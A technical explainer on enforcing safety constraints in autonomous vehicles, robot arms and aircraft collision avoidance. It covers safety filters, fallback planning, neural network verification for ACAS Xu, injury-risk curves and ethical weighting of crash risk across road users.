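A distance rule or a probability limit excludes unsafe actions, but the software still has to find a permitted one many times a second without driving the vehicle into a position where none is left. To enforce the limit, designers can build it into the planner, add a component that corrects the planner's commands, or train a network to respect it.

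### Planning with a way to stop

Most planners of this kind use model predictive control. The software predicts how the vehicle would move over the next few seconds under different commands and picks the sequence that best meets its objective while satisfying the constraints. It carries out only the first command, then plans again with new measurements.

A constraint that checks for collisions only within the planned period can miss one that becomes unavoidable soon after. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, can brake at 7 m/s² without delay, and plans one second ahead. When the wall is 30 m away, the constraint allows the vehicle to keep its speed, because it would still be 10 m from the wall a second later. The constraint doesn't rule this out until the wall is 20 m away, but the vehicle needs 28.6 m to stop. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the wall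 at 11 m/s.

A planner that looks only a short time ahead may follow permitted plans until the vehicle is too close to a wall to stop. Such a planner lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a permitted plan exists now and the vehicle follows it, a permitted plan will also exist at the next step. A longer horizon would help with the wall, but the usual way to get the guarantee is to attach a fallback manoeuvre to every plan. The software accepts a new plan only if it has verified that the vehicle can carry out the first step and then brake to a stop in clear space. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it verified last time.

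With ten planning steps a second, the vehicle covers 2 m per step. At 32 m from the wall, one more step at full speed would leave 30 m, which is enough to stop, so the software accepts the plan. At 30 m, another step would leave only 28 m, so the software rejects the plan, starts the stored braking manoeuvre and stops the vehicle 1.4 m from the wall. Because the software accepts a step only if the vehicle can still stop afterwards, a vehicle that starts with a verified stopping manoeuvre always has one.

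The stored manoeuvre also protects the vehicle when the planner runs out of computing time. However, the software must verify the stop against everything other road users might do in the meantime, usually with reachable sets. The stopping place must also be safe, which rules out the middle of a level crossing.

Switching suddenly to a fallback is unpleasant for passengers. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by optimising their two paths together, which steers the vehicle towards places where a safe manoeuvre exists. Their guarantee assumes that errors in measuring other vehicles stay within a known bound.

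Xu and colleagues base their claim of recursive feasibility on the fact that a straight line between any two points in their rectangle of permitted road stays inside the rectangle. This shows that a path exists, but not that a fast vehicle can stop before the rectangle ends.

*A Systematic Review of Safety-Oriented Model Predictive Control Methods for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that many studies assume obstacles move along paths known in advance. Planners for evasive manoeuvres often need a shorter horizon to run in real time, so they may not predict a collision until it is too late to avoid it. Studies that add learned models rarely include a fallback controller.

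### Correcting a command as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the planner alone and checks each command it produces. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits a command only if

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. If the planner proposes a command u_p, the filter solves a small optimisation problem: minimise (u − u_p)² over all commands u that satisfy the condition. A safe command passes through unchanged.

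For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a designer might choose h = d − τv, where d is the distance, v is the speed and τ is a time gap. The distance shrinks at rate v, and braking at b reduces the speed at rate b, so ḣ = −v + τb. Putting this into the condition gives

b ≥ (v − α(d − τv))/τ

With d = 30 m, v = 10 m/s, τ = 1.8 s and α = 0.5, h is 12 and the car must brake at a rate of at least (10 − 6)/1.8, or about 2.2 m/s². If the planner's command is to brake at 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 2.2, but it leaves a command of 3 m/s² unchanged. The table gives the minimum braking rate at other distances for the same speed.

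| Distance | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 32 | acceleration of no more than 3.3 m/s² |
| 38 m | 20 | no acceleration |
| 30 m | 12 | braking of at least 2.2 m/s² |
| 24 m | 6 | braking of at least 3.9 m/s² |
| 18 m | 0 | braking of at least 5.6 m/s² |

A larger α lets the car approach faster and brake later. With α = 1, the filter would require no braking at 30 m.

### Weak brakes, conflicting limits and wrong distances

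The proof that h stays positive assumes that the car can always brake as hard as the filter requires. At 20 m/s and 36 m from the obstacle, h is zero and the filter requires 11.1 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The optimisation problem therefore has no solution, even though the car could still stop in time by braking at 7 m/s². The error is more dangerous at 30 m/s, where h is zero at 54 m but the car needs 64 m to stop. Between those distances, the filter treats the car's position as safe when a collision is already certain.

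For a braking car, the designer can fix this simply by setting h = d − v²/(2 × 7), which subtracts the real braking distance. The filter then never requires more than 7 m/s² while h is positive. More complicated machines have no such formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would stay within every limit and end in a condition already known to be safe. As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region, the software gradually blends the pilot's command with the backup.

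A modified F-16 fighter jet flew with the filter in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and permitted airspace, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that a filter can control a fast machine near its physical limits. But the filter was given those limits in advance and did not have to detect them with a camera, so the flights did not test it with uncertain obstacles.

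Two constraints can also conflict. An obstacle ahead might require braking of at least 4 m/s² while a lorry close behind permits no more than 2 m/s². Designers often let the software violate a constraint at a high penalty. This guarantees an answer, but it also lets the software trade that constraint off against other goals. It is safer to relax the less important requirements first. The robot filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) relaxes only the requirement to follow the planned motion and keeps the collision constraints strict. This cannot help if the collision constraints conflict with each other.

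An error in the measured distance causes an error in the braking command. If the sensors measure 30 m when the obstacle is 25 m away, the filter requires braking at 2.2 m/s² instead of the correct 3.6 m/s². If the error stayed at 5 m, the car could hit the obstacle at up to 2.8 m/s without violating the filter's condition. The designer can subtract the largest expected error from every measurement, but the car will then brake earlier. Delay has a similar effect. Wilkinson and colleagues update their robot's map of obstacles 40 times a second, so a ball moving at 4 m/s travels 10 cm between updates.

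### Why a limit on the average is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on a second quantity, such as the number of collisions:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ c

Here R is the total reward in a run, C is the number of collisions in it, and E is the average over many runs. A common method raises the penalty for a collision during training while the average number of collisions exceeds c, and lowers it when the average falls below c. Safety Gym, released in 2019, is a shared set of tasks for comparing such methods.

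The limit applies to the average over runs, not to each run. Suppose c is 0.01 and one delivery run in 100 takes a robot through a crowded lobby. If the robot hits someone on every trip through the lobby and never anywhere else, it meets the limit exactly. If its owner then moves it to a hospital where one run in five crosses a crowded lobby, it will have 20 times as many collisions as the limit allows, with the same network.

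Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSA* that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, so a robot's behaviour still depends on how well its network handles unfamiliar scenes. This is a little unfair to constrained training, which does limit unsafe behaviour on average, but they are right that the training method doesn't check individual actions once the robot is working.

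Driving networks that turn camera images directly into a planned motion have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues point out that these networks absorb uncertainty into their parameters, so nobody can inspect the safety margin. Hiratsuka and colleagues cut their network's at-fault collisions by about two-thirds by adding a braking rule that runs during driving. The rule works like a crude safety filter that can only brake.

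### Robot policies with and without a filter

Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the banana", into arm movements. Hu and colleagues were the first to add a control barrier function to one. Their software uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the way, locates that object with a detector and a depth camera, and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, from touching the first.

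They also built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with everyday objects placed near the target or across the arm's path. Wilkinson and colleagues used it to compare that filter with their own, which protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their software builds an occupancy map and solves an equation over the empty space for an h that is zero on every surface and positive between them. Their method needs no list of obstacle classes and can follow an obstacle's real shape more closely than an ellipsoid does. The table gives the averages over 1,600 runs for each method, all with π0.5, a widely used model, controlling the arm.

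| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' full filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters prevented most collisions and helped the robot finish more tasks, because collisions often ruin a task. The full filter cut the collision rate to a third of the older filter's, but the robot safely completed about the same share of tasks with either one. In one group of tasks, the full filter reduced the completion rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some of these tasks failed because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

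Wilkinson and colleagues gave the older filter one advantage in the comparison by supplying the correct name of the obstacle, so it could not fail by avoiding the wrong object.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply safety constraints while the model is generating its movement. Across eight SafeLIBERO scenes with different target objects, their method avoided collisions in an average of 84 per cent of runs, compared with about 75 per cent for Hu and colleagues' filter. But it did worse than the filter in four of the eight scenes, and in one of them it avoided collisions in only 46 per cent of runs, compared with the filter's 78 per cent.

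A filter can also cause the model it protects to make errors, because pushing the arm off its planned path puts it in positions that the training data rarely covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) compares two responses. The filter can slow the arm without changing its path, which keeps the arm in familiar positions but leaves it stuck if something blocks the way. Alternatively, engineers can train the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after a detour. Slowing makes sense when the obstacle is a person who will soon move, but the extra training is more useful for stationary obstacles such as boxes.

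Wilkinson and colleagues also tried their filter on a real arm, using a model trained on 430 demonstrations without obstacles. The arm moved a banana to a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. This shows that the sensors and filter can keep up with a moving person, but so few trials cannot establish a collision rate.

### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

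Aircraft have used automatic collision avoidance for decades, and researchers have checked one such system more thoroughly than almost any other collision-avoidance policy. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) became widespread in the mid-1990s. It assumes both aircraft will keep flying in straight lines and tells the pilot to climb or descend if they would pass too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulations suggest TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS instruction.

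As traffic grew, TCAS produced too many unnecessary alerts, and its many hand-written rules were hard to change safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration supported the development of a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer works backwards from the closest approach to calculate the expected penalty of each instruction in every situation, allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond slowly. In flight, the system's sensors are imperfect, so it weights the table's entries by how likely each situation is and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

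Suppose a collision is counted as 10,000 times as bad as an alert. An alert that would cut the chance of a collision from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 prevents 4.5 times as much expected harm as it causes, so the system issues it. If the alert would cut the chance from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000, it prevents only 0.18 times as much harm as it causes, and the system doesn't issue it. The ratio is invented, but the method explains some behaviour that looks odd at first. When both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, the system may wait until it is clear which will end up higher. It may also issue no alert just before a collision that no instruction can prevent.

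ACAS X therefore weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert instead of enforcing a safety constraint, so it can withhold an alert when the risk is low enough. This is more reasonable in a last line of defence than in a primary system, because pilots who receive too many false alerts may stop trusting real ones. Regulators have accepted both TCAS and ACAS X as international standards.

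### What researchers proved about ACAS X

A table of costs is not proof of safety, and a wrong instruction could send one aircraft towards the other. Checking the table directly is impractical because it has half a trillion cases or more, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Researchers instead worked out the regions in which an instruction is safe, and proved that an aircraft will not collide if it starts safely and receives only such instructions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that these proofs depend on assumptions such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

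The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, took up more than 2 GB, too much for some aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 MB. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program for checking such networks. Each network contains 300 units that are either on or off, which makes too many combinations to test one by one. The program instead treats the network as a set of equations and searches a stated range of inputs for one that violates a given property, considering a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout that range.

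The table lists seven of the ten properties it checked. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft need not turn.

| Situation and required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: turn strongly right | 1 | proved |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
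| Similar intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | false |

The program proved the other three for one network each. Engineers judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their last instruction, but planned to retrain the network that failed the last test. The program used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the errors small, so its results fall slightly short of strict mathematical proof.

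None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide, because each describes a single output of a network, while a collision depends on a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the full loop of network and aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows commands instantly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Starting from positions less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart, they worked backwards to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there.

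Researchers checking neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance usually found a failure in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in. The researchers could prove safety only for a modified version that rounds its inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered an unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 m/s), and another covered a single fixed speed for each aircraft. In the original networks, they found a near collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

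Random testing would have missed many of these cases. When the two aircraft started at different heights and were closing vertically, near collisions averaged 0.07 per 1.5 million simulated encounters, so most batches of that size would have contained none.

Later work proved more, though for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked whether a network for vertical manoeuvres always chose from a set of instructions already proved safe. In some scenarios, this proved the network safe for an unlimited time. For others, they listed every region where the network was unsafe, which engineers could use to retrain it or decide when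 a fallback should take over.

These results apply to prototype networks, not to the ACAS X tables that regulators accepted. They are still the best illustration of what verification can do for a learned policy. Verification found dangerous behaviour that millions of simulations could miss, but it proved safety only under narrow conditions.

### Obstacles missing from the input

Every method above calculates safety from a list or map of obstacles, so it can protect only against obstacles that the list or map includes. Wilkinson and colleagues' robot still had collisions in simulation, where the measurements contained no noise. They attribute these partly to objects that the sensors never observed and partly to held objects that slipped in the gripper and stuck out further than the software assumed.

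Preparing the input can also remove real obstacles. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle, but their software first discards the 20 per cent of measured points furthest from its centre to remove stray readings. If the obstacle is a mug, the discarded points could include the handle. Wilkinson and colleagues' software erases everything in a box around the banana and the bowl from its map so that the robot can touch them. If someone reached into the bowl, their fingers would probably be erased too.

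A learned filter can work without a map, but it loses the safety guarantee. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a network that learned from a conventional filter with full knowledge of the scene, then ran on camera images alone. It reduced collisions for several navigation policies, but getting one such filter to work in unfamiliar places is left to future work. If the network fails to recognise an obstacle, there is no separate distance calculation to correct the error.

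The car in the worked example would have the same problem if its sensors missed a mattress 30 m ahead. If they reported the nearest obstacle as 200 m away, h would be 182 instead of 12, and the filter would let the car accelerate towards the mattress as hard as its engine allowed.

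## Reducing harm when a collision cannot be avoided

If a car detects a person or a mattress too late to stop or steer clear, no command satisfies the collision constraint. The choice of command still matters, because an impact at 20 km/h does far less harm than one at 50 km/h. A planner that checks only whether it can avoid contact doesn't account for this difference. Uber, for example, had programmed its SUV in Tempe to slow only gradually once braking could no longer prevent a collision.

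### From probability to expected harm

To compare collisions, a planner needs an estimate of severity, usually the probability of a given level of injury. It can then calculate the expected harm of each plan by adding up the possible outcomes:

expected harm = Σ P(outcome) × severity(outcome)

Suppose one plan has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and another has a 30 per cent chance of hitting them at 20 km/h. A planner that minimises the probability of collision chooses the first. But the risk of serious injury if the pedestrian is hit is about 55 per cent at 50 km/h and 7 per cent at 20 km/h, so the overall chance of serious injury is about 5.5 per cent under the first plan and about 2 per cent under the second.

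Severity also depends on which parts of the two vehicles collide. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and give every pair of circles its own severity function, so a side impact can count as more severe than a rear impact. They add up severity over all the positions, headings and speeds the other vehicle might have. The calculation is fast enough for real-time planning. Because the circles extend slightly beyond the vehicles, the method tends to overstate the probability of a collision.

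It is less cautious about severity. When several pairs of circles overlap, it averages their values, so a milder impact at the front can partly hide a severe one at the side. The paper's example measures severity by kinetic energy, which is easy to compute but doesn't translate directly into injuries.

### How injury risk rises with speed

Researchers estimate injury risk from recorded crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit someone aged 16 or over. They used a medical scale that grades a person's worst injury from 0 (none) to 6, and counted grade 3 and above as serious. They then fitted logistic curves, which have this form:

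P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b(v − 42.8))))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h, and 42.8 is the average speed in the sample. For a serious or fatal injury to an average adult hit by a vehicle of average height, a is −0.46 and b is 0.091. Each extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of such an injury by about 2.5. The table shows the results of the formulas at several speeds.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
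|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h (12 mph) | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 41% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 61% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 78% | 55% | 8% |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 89% | 75% | 24% |
| 70 km/h (43 mph) | 95% | 88% | 52% |

Road-safety researchers often define a safe impact speed as one with a 10 per cent risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller put that speed at 24 km/h (15 mph). The shape of the vehicle matters more at higher speeds. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 52 per cent for a vehicle with a front as high as a typical passenger car's and 91 per cent for one with a front as high as a typical pickup's. Tall fronts also tend to throw people forward, where the vehicle may run over them.

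These curves are less precise than the formula makes them appear. An earlier US study found a 10 per cent risk of death at 39 km/h, where Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about 2 per cent. In German data, the risk reached 10 per cent at 56 km/h. Some of the difference comes from vehicle size and some from sampling, since crash databases contain too many severe cases and researchers have to correct for this. Monfort and Mueller also left out children, so their curve can't be used to estimate how much the low impact speed helped the nine-year-old in Santa Monica. In all the studies, though, risk climbs steeply with speed, and a planner needs little more information than that to choose braking.

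### Braking in lane or swerving

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a person steps into its lane 15 m ahead. The software responds in 0.3 s, during which the car covers 4.5 m. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 10.5 m gives an impact speed of

√(15² − 2 × 7 × 10.5) ≈ 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h.

At that speed the curve gives a 19 per cent risk of serious injury.

The car could instead swerve left, but another object, either a person or an empty cardboard box, stands 2 m to the left and would be in its path. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so if the car uses 5.6 m/s² of the 7 m/s² available to steer, it has only √(7² − 5.6²) = 4.2 m/s² left for braking. It would hit the object at 42 km/h, with a 37 per cent risk of serious injury if the object is a person and none if it is a box. We also assume that the swerve adds a 5 per cent chance of serious injury to somebody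 because the car might slide out of control.

| Probability that the object is a person | Serious injuries per 100 cases if the car brakes | Serious injuries per 100 cases if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 9 |
| 30% | 19 | 16 |
| 50% | 19 | 24 |
| 90% | 19 | 38 |

Swerving is better if the probability that the object is a person is below about 37 per cent, so the decision depends on the classifier's calibration. If the software gives such objects a 30 per cent probability of being a person, but half of them turn out to be people, it will swerve and raise the expected number of serious injuries from 19 to 24 per 100 cases. A planner that keeps only the most likely label does worse still, because it treats an object with a 49 per cent probability of being a person as a box.

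Earlier braking would have made the choice much easier. If the car had started to respond 0.2 s sooner, braking in its lane would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 km/h and the risk of serious injury to 8 per cent. If it had started 0.5 s sooner, it would have stopped about 2 m short of the person. Braking lowers the speed of almost any collision, so the software can start braking before it has identified the objects.

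In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that when a lone car will hit something whether it brakes or swerves, it should always brake in a straight line. Sharp steering leaves less grip for braking, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one. A spinning car may also strike something side-on, which is much more dangerous for the people inside. Davnall cites a study in which a driver whose speed changed by 30 mph had a 3 per cent risk of death in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in a side impact. Pedestrians can also react more easily to a car that keeps going straight, whereas someone jumping back to the pavement could land in the path of a swerving car.

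The example doesn't fully support the word "always", since swerving was clearly better when the object was probably a box. But in the example, the software was given the object's position, the available grip and the chance of a slide. With less than a second to act, a car will rarely have good enough estimates of all three to justify swerving. If the next lane is clearly empty, steering can avoid the collision, and Davnall's argument doesn't apply.

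### When hard braking adds to the harm

The main exception to early, hard braking is when another vehicle is following too closely. Suppose a car and a van are both travelling at 20 m/s, with the van 10 m behind. The van's driver takes 1.5 s to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car also brakes at 7 m/s², the van hits it at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). If the car brakes at only 3 m/s², the van slows in time to avoid hitting it.

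Gentle braking is therefore better if the object ahead is a loose tarpaulin, Davnall's own example. The comparison changes if the object is a person, because a car's seats and bodywork protect its occupants from a rear impact, while a pedestrian has no such protection. Davnall doubts that software can safely judge which objects are worth hitting, and leans towards braking hard as a general policy. A car with good rear sensors can do better in some cases by starting to brake gently while there is still doubt about the object, which also gives the driver behind more time.

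Bends and slippery roads create another exception. A car taking a bend of 30 m radius at 12 m/s needs 12²/30 = 4.8 m/s² of sideways grip. If the road provides 7 m/s² in total, √(7² − 4.8²) = 5.1 m/s² is left for braking. If the road is wet and provides only 5 m/s², just 1.4 m/s² is left. Braking harder would make the car slide wide, perhaps into oncoming traffic. The remedy is again to slow down earlier, before the bend.

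### The utility pole in Phoenix

A severity estimate can also cause a collision that the vehicle could easily have avoided. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix, Arizona, pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. It was travelling at 8 mph, and the poles stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The crash damaged the vehicle but injured nobody.

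Waymo filed recall 24E-049 on 10 June, covering 672 vehicles. The filing describes a combination of four conditions that could lead to such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example during a pullover.
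4. No other object stood nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how it calculates or uses the score. Presumably such a score lets a vehicle brush past overhanging leaves or drive over a paper bag without braking. But a score that is too low can lead to a collision. Suppose a planner multiplies the damage score by 1,000 to get the penalty for hitting an object, then compares it with a penalty of 5 for stopping somewhere less convenient. If the pole has a score of 0.5, the penalty for hitting it is 500 and the planner chooses to stop elsewhere. If the pole has a score of 0.002, the penalty is 2, and the planner chooses to drive into it even though it has calculated that contact is certain.

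A severity estimate depends on how the software classifies the object, so the software can detect an object, locate it accurately and still allow a collision. Averaging the severity score over the possible classes would help. If the software assigns a 90 per cent probability to foliage, with a score of 0.002, and 10 per cent to a pole, with a score of 0.5, the average score is about 0.05. The planner's cost for contact is then about 52, so it avoids the object. But averaging doesn't help if the software assigns a very high probability to the wrong class.

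It is safer to forbid contact with anything that might be solid whenever a collision-free plan exists, and to compare plans by severity only when every plan involves a collision. The missing map edge would have had much the same effect, keeping the vehicle away from the pole whatever the pole's score. This rule would bring back some needless stops for leaves and bags, but these matter little at pullover speed.

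Waymo updated the software in every affected vehicle between 29 May and 3 June, and all were using a corrected map by 6 June. However, *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) points out that Waymo had not explained how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Utility poles are common, so the error should have been easy to find before a crash.

### Whose risk should count

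Expected harm usually falls on several people, and adding it up is already a choice about how to share it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) expresses four such choices as equations. The first three can lead to different decisions, for example when an automated car overtakes a cyclist with a truck in the lane on its other side. The risks in the table are invented, and each is a collision probability per million manoeuvres multiplied by a harm score between 0 and 1.

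| Plan | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Pass midway | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 7.2 × 0.5 = 3.6 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pass slowly | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 30 × 0.2 = 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

A planner that minimises total harm passes close to the cyclist. The argument for minimising total harm is that fewer people get hurt over many journeys. The objection is that the cyclist bears four times the passenger's risk, although the car creates most of the danger.

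A planner that treats two people equally by minimising the difference between their risks passes midway between them. This stops it from putting the danger on one person to keep the total low. On this rule alone, however, a plan that gave both people a risk of 50 would score just as highly, because the difference would still be zero.

Geisslinger and colleagues base a rule that protects the worst-off on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. They apply it to the greatest harm that could happen, however unlikely. A planner following this rule passes a cyclist slowly, which keeps the worst possible injury mild. But because the rule ignores probability, the planner does this even though the chance of hitting the cyclist is three times as high.

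The fourth position gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger. If a cyclist rides through a red light, the planner might count only 60 per cent of their risk. Supporters argue that people who follow the rules shouldn't bear the risk created by those who break them, and that pedestrians might otherwise learn to step in front of automated cars because the cars always yield. But software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running from an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the reduction below 100 per cent, so the planner always gives some weight to the rule-breaker's safety. They also assign some responsibility to motor vehicles for their mass alone.

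### Testing an ethical planner

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one. To estimate harm, it first computes how much a collision would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The change in each vehicle's speed depends on the masses m_A and m_B, the speeds v_A and v_B, and the angle α between the two directions of travel. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide head-on at 10 m/s each, the car's speed changes by 18.2 m/s and the truck's by 1.8 m/s. Logistic curves fitted to US crash data then convert this change into a probability of serious injury, with one curve for vehicle occupants and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

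Next, the planner sets aside every path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If any paths remain, it weighs risk against progress and comfort. Otherwise, it minimises the risk cost alone. This is sensible because safety matters more than arriving on time once the vehicle is in danger.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) tested versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The combined version uses weights from a survey of 247 people, with 53 per cent for total harm, 35 per cent for the worst-off and 12 per cent for equality. The table shows the harm scores summed over all the collisions.

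| What the planner minimises | Automated vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Its own passengers' risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
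| Weighted combination | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Considering risk at all brought the largest improvement. Even the planner that considered only its own passengers' risk roughly halved the total harm, since most ways of avoiding a collision protect both sides. Compared with that planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, while harm to the automated vehicle rose by 6 per cent. The passengers' average calculated risk rose by about half, from a very low level. This increase matters commercially because surveys suggest that people prefer to ride in cars that prioritise their passengers.

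Minimising total risk alone did almost exactly as well as the combination. The rule about the worst possible harm, used alone, led to nearly as much total harm as ignoring risk. These results favour a planner that mainly minimises total harm and puts some limit on how unevenly it spreads the risk.

The evidence is limited because many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous. The other road users also followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, which made it impossible to test the responsibility rule. Few collisions harmed pedestrians or cyclists, so small differences between planners in that harm may be due to chance.

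Two other simulation studies also found benefits from planning around risk. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) reports that a modified planner reduced the harm caused by the automated vehicle from 11.50 to 9.86 and the harm caused by third parties from 10.84 to 8.30. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) found that a lower limit on acceptable risk can reduce the risk in the vehicle's plans. In February 2023, TUM (2023), the Munich university where Geisslinger and colleagues worked, announced plans to try the original planner on a research vehicle in real traffic.

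### Public preferences and official rules

The best-known study of public opinion on these questions is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It showed people two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which the car should choose. Participants from more than 200 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. They tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. As Davnall notes, they also preferred the car to hit a criminal rather than an ordinary adult, and slightly preferred it to hit an ordinary adult rather than an executive or an athlete.

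Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already rejected several of these preferences. Its rules put human life ahead of animals and property, but prohibit distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, and state that people who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't. The commission concluded that no general program can settle a choice between one life and another, because the right decision depends on the situation.

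The rules ban offsetting victims but allow "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". A commission member interviewed in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* explains that the programmers don't know who the future victims will be. Lowering everyone's risk in advance is therefore different from choosing to kill an identified person to save others.

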